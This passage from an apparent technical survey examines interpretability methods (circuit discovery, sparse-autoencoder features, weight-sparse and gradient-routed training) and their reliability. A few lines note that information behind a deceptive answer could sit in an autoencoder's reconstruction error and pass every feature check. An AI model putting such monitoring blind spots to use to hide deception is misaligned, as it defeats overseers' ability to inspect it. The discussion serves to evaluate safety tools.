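A part that matters for IOI may matter just as much for other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani took the highest-scoring 10% of parts as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of parts that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits. They did this first with heads and whole MLPs as the parts, then with single MLP neurons.

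A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur from prompt to prompt. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. These are the results with EAP-IG:

| | Heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when the removed circuit is the task's own | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

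Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs are consistent, but removing one damages other tasks about as much as its own. Removing a circuit made of neurons mostly damages its own task, but these circuits describe only a small part of what happens on any one prompt. A second scoring method gave the same contrast. The exception was indirect object identification (IOI), where removing the neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

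The larger circuits aren't specific to their tasks, because they consist largely of the same MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six tasks' circuits have 17 components in common, 14 of which are whole MLPs. These shared components are like a code library that every program calls, so if a task fails when they are deleted, that doesn't show that they are specific to that task.

Changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23% on average at the level of heads and MLPs, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

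### Circuits that mix or miss mechanisms

Researchers draw a circuit's boundary partly by choosing the prompts, and a high faithfulness score can't show whether those prompts belong together. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing addition with entity binding, a task in which the prompt states which object is in each box and the model must name the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on its own task and −0.17 on entity binding, so the two tasks needed different edges. A search on an equal mixture of both tasks returned one circuit, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% from both. Someone who didn't know the prompts were mixed would have had no reason to suspect that the result combined two circuits.

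The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each. They then tested 136 pairs of variants across three models:

- In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant.
- In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did.
- In 7 pairs, neither did.

In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that task and 0.27 on retrieving the eighth. Scores like these are better evidence of separate mechanisms than a difference in edges. Overlap between circuits didn't reliably predict which ones would transfer. The median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for pairs that transferred one way and 45% for pairs that didn't transfer.

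Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this mostly put the two variants into different groups. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits weren't consistently better separated than those from random groups, so researchers can use the method to decide where to look for a second mechanism, but not to count mechanisms reliably.

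### Sources of variation

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three ways results can vary: when similar prompts are resampled, when prompts are reworded, and from one prompt to the next. Each has a different cause and remedy.

Variation between samples comes partly from how EAP-IG scores edges. It multiplies an edge's total change by its average gradient, as if the value changed at a steady rate. Suppose the value goes from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays at 1, and the gradient is 4 during the first step and 0 during the second. The true effect on the answer is 4 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4, but EAP-IG computes 1 × (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step and gets 4. The circuits it found in different samples overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

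Even with better scoring, the circuit found for a task depends on the prompt's wording. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups by sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost nothing across groups. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that low overlap alone can't establish that the mechanisms differ, but Rai and colleagues' failed transfers make the doubt reasonable. Wu and colleagues also report a case in which patching a circuit found on another sentence encouraged singular verbs when it was meant to encourage plural ones.

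Variation between single prompts is less worrying, because much of it comes from the faithfulness formula, which divides by the size of the full network's effect. That effect can be close to zero. If the network changes a probability difference by 0.01 and the circuit changes it by 0.11, faithfulness is 11, although the two effects differ by only 0.1. On one prompt, Wu and colleagues found that the distance from perfect faithfulness rose from 0.27 with 31 edges to about 80 with a larger circuit.

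### Certifying a circuit

Every result so far comes from the prompts somebody tried. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit agrees with its network on every input in a region, such as all the images that differ from a given one by no more than a small amount. For a region $Z$ and a tolerance $\delta$, they require

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

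Tools called verifiers can prove statements of this kind, but they usually work on one network at a time. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network and a copy of it into one larger network with a shared input. They fix the parts of the copy outside the circuit at constant values. The verifier then either proves that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$ or leaves the circuit uncertified.

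A second version of this encoding removes the need to choose replacement values such as zeros or means. It runs the circuit on a fixed image and the full network on any image in the region, and the parts outside the circuit take their values from the full network. A proof then covers every set of replacement values that the region can produce.

They tested four small image networks, using single neurons as the parts for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the rest. An ordinary search, which checked agreement only on sample images, produced circuits that often failed elsewhere in the region:

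| Images | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, ordinary | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

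All the certified circuits held throughout because they were constructed to, and they needed at most a few more parts than those found by ordinary searches. The ordinary searches took less than a second. Of the circuits found by replacing the values of excluded parts with zeros or means, 33–63% passed the stricter test.

This guarantee is close to a contract, because the circuit's output is within $\delta$ of the network's for every input in the region. It doesn't ensure that the output is correct, so if the network misreads a stop sign, a certified circuit will misread it too. Verifiers also can't yet handle large language models.

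Another weakness is that changing a few examples in the dataset can change the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by deleting each example with probability $p$, running any existing circuit search on the rest, and repeating this 1,000 times. The method includes a part in the circuit if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, and excludes it if it is absent from more than that fraction. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the part out.

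We can work out how many edits the vote can survive. Suppose someone changes $r$ examples. A random run deletes all of them with probability $p^r$, and the changes then make no difference. They can therefore shift a part's share of the vote by at most $1 - p^r$. A part that starts above $\tau$ keeps its majority if $\tau - (1 - p^r)$ is at least one half, which gives

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

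The usual settings for images, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, give $r = 1$, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced example. Larger datasets allow more deletion, and Anani and colleagues reach a radius of $r = 59$.

Leaving out the unstable parts makes circuits smaller. On IOI, the certified circuit for GPT-2 small has 58% fewer edges than the ordinary one, and both are 100% accurate. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, certified circuits score 94%, against 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network.

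The 94% accuracy is impressive, but it casts doubt on the circuit as an explanation, because a circuit that succeeds where the network fails isn't reproducing what the network does. Anani and colleagues also test the crocodile circuit only on pictures of crocodiles, which favours it, since a program that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

Neither kind of certificate guarantees that a circuit is unique. In the six-node network, the circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ both agree with the full network on every input. A stable vote also depends on the search method, so two methods could each return a different stable circuit.

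### Circuits as units

A circuit has a better specification than most heads because its task defines the correct answer independently of the network. For the sentence about the drink, "Mary" must rank above "John". Because the circuit starts from the input tokens, a tester can also write realistic inputs for it, which nobody can do for a head in a late layer. But the specification covers only the task's prompts and the circuit's final answer, so the heads inside the circuit still have only descriptions.

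The main weakness of circuits is that their boundaries depend on the prompts, the scoring method, the threshold and sometimes the order of the search. Two engineers studying the same task in the same network could therefore reasonably identify different circuits.

A circuit can be run on its own, but the results are hard to interpret. Many circuits work only while the rest of the network supplies patched values, and fail when those values are set to zero. Circuits that do run alone may reach the right answer differently from the intact network, as the three-edge circuit may do.

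To test composition, suppose a fault in the six-node network makes $v_6$ output $x_1$ instead of 0. Both $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ still pass every test, but the full network now outputs $x_2 \oplus x_1$, which is wrong on two of the four inputs. A correct circuit guarantees a correct network only if the parts outside it don't change the answer, and testing the circuit can't establish that. Hadad and colleagues' proofs establish it for small networks, within the region the proofs cover. In a language model, an engineer would also need to know which prompts each circuit handles, and what happens when a prompt activates several circuits that share MLPs.

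## Sparse-autoencoder features: parts learned by a second network

The circuits in the last section are made of heads, MLPs and neurons, and any of these may carry several unrelated pieces of information because of superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate these pieces by rewriting the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A feature is one of these directions together with a number measuring how strongly it is active.

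### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers pick a place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and collect its activation vectors on a large amount of text. For each vector $x$, the SAE's encoder computes one number per feature, nearly all of them zero. This list of numbers is the sparse code $f(x)$. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

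$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zeros. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to reduce a loss with two terms, the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

A larger $\lambda$ produces a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest numbers.

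As an invented example, suppose the activation at the final "to" in the sentence about Mary, John and the drink is $(3, 0.5)$, where the first number means "the answer is Mary" and the second means "someone is shopping". The dictionary has three directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and subtracts 0.5, which gives 2.5, 0 and −1.9. It then sets the negative value to 0, so the code is $(2.5, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns $(2.5, 0)$. The squared error is 0.5 and, with $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 2.5, so the loss is 3.

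An encoder that subtracted nothing would produce the code $(3, 0.5, 0)$ and reconstruct the activation exactly, but its loss would be 3.5. Training pushes toward the first encoder because its loss is lower, even though it understates "Mary" and omits the shopping.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The model runs on $x$, which is the reconstruction plus an error. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. The average squared error fell from 2.72 with the smallest dictionary to 1.14 with the largest, but the last doubling lowered it only from 1.21 to 1.14.

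Larger dictionaries may never remove all of an SAE's reconstruction error. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), about half of the error vector is a linear function of the activation. The other half seems to contain fewer unlearned features, but it still accounts for a proportional share of the harm to the model's performance when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

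A tester who checked every feature would therefore have tested only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, not the original activation $x$. If the information behind a deceptive answer is in the error, $x - \hat{x}$, every feature can pass. Researchers who experiment on features often add the error back so that the model's output doesn't change. This is sensible when studying one feature, but the untested error still influences the answer.

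### The hope of a complete list

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model. With such a list, they might be able to directly check safety properties, such as a model never lying. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set is equally good), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided further). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

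Stitching tests whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a complete set of features by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. In GPT-2, a feature counted as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Adding novel features tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the one with 768. One of them responds to "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's.

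The remaining features in the larger SAE resembled ones the smaller SAE already had. Some were narrower versions of a single feature, and others resembled several at once. Leask and colleagues explain the second kind with coloured shapes. A dictionary with three colours and three shapes has six features and uses two to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although its features contain no new information.

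To test whether features can be divided further, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time. The pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the Einstein feature may contain something they miss, but it is hard to call a feature atomic when it has recognisable pieces.

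### Do different runs find the same features?

Uniqueness is the easiest property to test, because the test only requires training the same SAE twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other run. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%.

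Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, so any single run misses features that people can understand.

The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with the sum penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and that larger dictionaries agreed less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and compared only the decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

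The unstable features matter less than you would expect from their number. Removing a set of stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of activation space, but each run divided the region along different directions, so the runs reproduced the same information in different units.

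Even a fixed dictionary does not always determine which features are active. Suppose a dictionary contains $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and a code may use two of them. The activation $(1.4, 1.4)$ equals 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, but it also equals the third plus the fourth. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that some dictionaries allow such a choice whatever encoder one starts with. They also show that codes become nearly unique if, among other conditions, features that occur together point in different enough directions. Their modified SAE gave more consistent results from run to run.

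Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more hopeful about a canonical list. They prove that if every activation is a sum of a few true features, larger SAEs should recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs also appeared at all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. Some general features that disappeared at middle sizes came back at the largest.

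Their theory also assumes that features vary in strength independently, which limits the blue-square problem. A single "blue square" direction works only if blue and square always occur in the same proportion. If one picture is strongly blue and faintly square, and another is the reverse, that direction can't describe both without error.

These results are the best evidence so far that SAEs find real units. But they come from embedding models, whereas Leask and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose, studied models that generate text. Even in these results, about 30% of the features in the smaller SAEs did not persist.

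### A general feature with gaps

A feature can also be inactive on an input it should apply to because a narrower feature is active instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. The paper used a task with an obvious right answer, naming the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead.

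The narrow "short" feature had absorbed the role of the general "starts with S" feature. Ablating the "short" feature hurt the model's ability to name the letter S far more than ablating any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, ablating that feature had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty favors absorption. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" are directions at right angles, each present at strength 1. Two separate features add 2 to the penalty. One feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the same vector at strength $\sqrt{2}$ and adds only 1.41. In an artificial test with four known features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested,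 including hundreds that other researchers had published.

Spelling determines when the "starts with S" feature should activate, regardless of when it actually does. By that standard the feature fails on "short", but the model itself handled the word correctly, so the error is in the SAE. When a feature fails a test, the tester therefore still has to work out whether the fault is in the SAE or the model.

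### What a test of one feature measures

Three measures of a feature are easy to confuse. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit its description. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the feature. Causal effect is how much the model's output changes when someone ablates the feature or alters its value.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer has 10,000 requests, 200 of them harmful, and a feature described as "harmful request":

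| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 48 | 2 |
| Feature inactive | 152 | 9,798 |

The feature is active on 50 texts, and 48 of them are harmful requests, so its precision is 96%. But there are 200 harmful requests in total, so its sensitivity is only 24%. Researchers usually describe a feature by reading the texts that activate it. If they did that here, "harmful requests" would look like an excellent description, because they would not see the 152 harmful requests the feature misses. The feature's accuracy of 98.5% doesn't help either, since a feature that was never active would score 98%.

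Many published scores have this kind of blind spot. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 of them. One check deletes half of the labels marking where a concept is present, and the other adds an equal number of false ones. A sound score should fall in both cases, but only five did so reliably. One of the five is F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 0.38 in the example. Correlation also passed, but it failed when half of the test inputs were chosen because they strongly activate the unit. Choosing inputs this way is common because it saves effort, but the resulting sample contains too few of the cases that a feature misses.

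Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured a feature's sensitivity without first writing a description of it. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate the feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They examined 1,347 features that score well on interpretability, from an SAE with a million features. Of these, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

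People judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so poor imitation doesn't explain the failures.

Most of the features passed, and only about 6% of the interpretable ones missed half or more of the new texts. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs because those features were too rare or stopped responding when their example texts were shortened, so the remaining features may be the simpler ones. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

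The test is also lenient. A feature that responds only to requests for weapons could score perfectly on texts like its own examples and still miss every request for malware. To find that gap, the tester needs to define "harmful request" without looking at the feature.

Causal effect needs a test of its own. The "short" feature affects the model's spelling, although its description doesn't mention spelling.

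### Comparison with random features

If good scores show that an SAE has found the model's real features, an SAE made largely of random directions should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random and trained the rest. In another, each decoder direction could turn at most about 37 degrees from its random start. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights instead.

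Sparse autoencoders that stayed near their random start scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On tests of whether single features track a known concept, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 after full training. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will always contain some that match a concept by chance.

Two other measures separate the versions better. One is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains. The other is causal editing, which copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The figures are for Gemma-2-2B, and the two columns come from different types of SAE:

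| Version | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The second row is the most striking, but its directions are not really random, because a turn of 37 degrees in a space of 2,304 dimensions leaves plenty of room for learning. The fully fixed versions did clearly worse on both measures, so training does help. The interpretability scores are the least informative, although most people would take them as a sign that a feature is real.

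Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features to recover them. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three types recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a dictionary too small for all the features will find the common ones first, but these dictionaries were large enough for every feature. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

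### Atomic by choice

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose a clearer goal, which is that features should form a set of "atomic interpretable units". They derive five criteria:

- Each feature stands for one concept.
- No two features stand for the same concept.
- Together, the features cover every concept.
- No feature is permanently inactive.
- Only a few features are active on any one input.

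"Atomic" here means only that an explanation doesn't divide the unit further, much as in ISO's definition of a software unit. This is a weaker and more realistic requirement than Leask and colleagues' version.

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs. A language model described each sampled feature, and a judge used the description to rank three texts by how strongly they activate the feature. The judge got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. The gap is small and doesn't appear in two of the seven SAE types, but ideally the features that contribute most would be the clearest. In the median SAE, they also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

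Near-duplicates can be hard to spot because they may respond to different text. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature responds to "the" and another to "whose" and the possessive "'s". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. When Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction while the model processed the same set of prompts, both raised the score of the same next token, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. Someone who tested the features separately would count two units, although they have nearly the same effect on the model.

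### Useful without being canonical

Leask and colleagues still see a use for SAEs. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, without claiming that the model itself uses those units.

This defence works well when a developer keeps using one SAE with one model. The features are then fixed, so the developer can use labelled examples to measure how well one of them detects harmful requests. The result holds for that SAE and model even if another seed would have produced different features. Gerasimov and colleagues also built SAEs from features that recur across many runs. These explained almost as much variance as ordinary SAEs, so a developer may be able to get stable features without losing much accuracy.

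An SAE may not be the best tool for detecting a concept that someone can already label. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling task, no SAE feature performed as well as a simple linear classifier trained on the same activations. But an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to label.

A sparse-autoencoder feature that tracks deception on labelled texts is evidence that the model represents deception. Failing to find one is weak evidence that it doesn't, because the autoencoder may have missed the feature, split it across several others, or left it in the reconstruction error.

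### Features against the four conditions

A trained feature has an exact boundary, but the boundary depends on the seed, the dictionary size and the sparsity setting. Features that recur in nearly every run come closest to having a boundary independent of these choices. An SAE is trained after the model it divides, so the model's later layers were not trained to work with its features.

Most features have only a description that someone wrote after reading their activations. A few, such as "starts with S", can be specified without looking at the activations. Even then, the specification covers only when the feature should be active, not how strongly, and strength matters because the decoder multiplies the feature's direction by it.

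Running a feature takes very little arithmetic, but its input is an activation vector that all the earlier layers produced. In a TopK SAE, a feature is also active only if its value is among the $k$ largest, so the same feature could have a different output on the same input if the other features in the dictionary were different.

Composition is exact at one place in the network, where the features' contributions, the decoder's bias and the error add up to the activation. But later layers can combine the same features in many ways, so GPT-2 small could have a perfectly accurate feature for "Mary appears once" and still answer "John". To rule that out, an engineer would need to know what the later layers do with both the feature and the error.

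## Networks trained to have separable parts

Researchers look for circuits and SAE features after training, and different searches find different parts. A developer could instead train a network to have separate parts from the start, much as a programmer divides a program into functions before writing them.

### What modularity means and how to measure it

A network is modular if its components form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups, and if each group performs only its own function. Connections and functions need separate measurements.

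For connections, a common score compares the share that fall inside groups with the share expected by chance. Let $m$ be the number of connections, $L_c$ the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ the number of connection ends attached to that group:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right].$$

Suppose six neurons form two triangles joined by a single connection. Each triangle contains three of the seven connections and seven of the 14 connection ends. Treating each triangle as a group gives a modularity score of 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36. Treating all six neurons as one group gives a score of 0.

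We can't tell from a high score what the groups do, so Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from functions. They froze a trained network's weights and learned an on/off switch for each one, keeping only the weights that a chosen task needed. One network received four numbers and returned two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, each reduced to its last two digits. The network learned addition twice, in largely separate weights, whereas a programmer would write one addition function and call it twice. After Csordás and colleagues removed the weights needed for the first sum, a simple feedforward network got 20% of the first sums right and 94% of the second.

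The two adders are fairly separable, which makes testing easier. But if one adder passes a test, that is no evidence about the other, so the tester has to run the same tests on both.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have missed modules by looking only at single neurons. Suppose one task uses the sum of two neurons' activations and another uses their difference. Removing either neuron damages both tasks. Removing the direction $(1, 1)$ damages only the first, and removing $(1, -1)$ damages only the second. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

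Saha and colleagues tested recurrent networks, which process an input step by step, on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks with no obvious similarity, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. For each network, they learned a way to divide its internal state into a part for each task and a remainder. They then set one task's part to zero at every step and measured accuracy on both tasks. The score below is higher when removing each part lowers accuracy only on that part's task. The two networks use different nonlinear functions, softplus and tanh.

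| Parts made of | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at any angle, within a limit | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network has fairly separate directions for these tasks, but no separate groups of neurons. Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in image models and grammar from meaning in language models. In those models, they checked only which inputs lay close together in each part, so we don't yet know whether removing one part would leave the other function intact.

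These modules still don't count as units, because the researcher has to name two tasks before the search can divide the state, and a different pair could divide it differently. The remainder can also hold information that the tasks use.

### Training with mostly zero weights

One way to get simpler parts is to allow fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream.

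They wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything outside it was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the intact network severely damaged performance on its task.

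The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. An attention head finds the mark using the first neuron and copies its kind using the second. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even this very clean circuit isn't isolated from it.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to find a fault in the model. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. From this, they predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket, which Python's grammar doesn't allow. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

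Explanations based on pruned circuits need checking, because a circuit may behave differently in isolation than it does in the full model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results on simple stories and then tested pruning on a nonsensical task. The circuit had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", where the sentence called for "he" or "she". Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task. Some nodes also changed roles when isolated. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned model.

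Drori also tried a simplified version of the IOI task, in which the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori attributes these failures to the pruning method rather than to sparse training. The method replaced missing activations with zeros, which may be less faithful than the averages Gao and colleagues used.

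Sparse training may also make parts as small as single weights understandable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike those in dense models. But one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so a description that fits one task may not fit another.

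### Confining what a network learns

Gradient routing fixes the boundary before training. Normally, each training example can change any weight in the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead block some of the gradients, depending on the example. In its simplest form, the update to a weight $w$ from example $x$ is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m_w(x)\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w},$$

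where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and $m_w(x)$ is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. The network can still use all its weights to produce an answer. Cloud and colleagues actually put the masks on activations, which blocks the gradients passing back through them.

The first test used a network that compresses a picture of a digit into 32 numbers and then redraws it. Training routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the rest. A separate decoder that received only the second half could redraw 5–9 but not 0–4. This is a proper isolated test because the decoder was trained on all ten digits.

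Separation was less clean in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general web text, because the rest of the network had come to depend on them. After brief retraining on general text and then on two biology examples, the increases were 0.18 on the biology text and 0.03 on the general text, so the deletion had removed something specific to biology.

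Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, masked the weights' own gradients and switched off the reserved weights for some of the ordinary text, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They also measured how much knowledge leaks into the rest of the network when some examples are unlabelled. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, the non-Spanish weights learned as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, about 0.7% as many. Once some neurons specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those neurons.

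Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each topic its own small MLP beside the main one in every layer. Their method, GRAM, adds together the outputs of whichever modules are on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

The main module $E_1$ is always on. During training on general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random extra module, so $E_1$ learns to work both with and without one.

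Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separate models, each trained for one topic without the other topics' data. Each model's score was the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the text equally well. On children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose module was on, compared with 0.96 for the separate models. With one topic's module off, GRAM's score on that topic fell to 0.61, compared with 0.65 for models trained without those stories.

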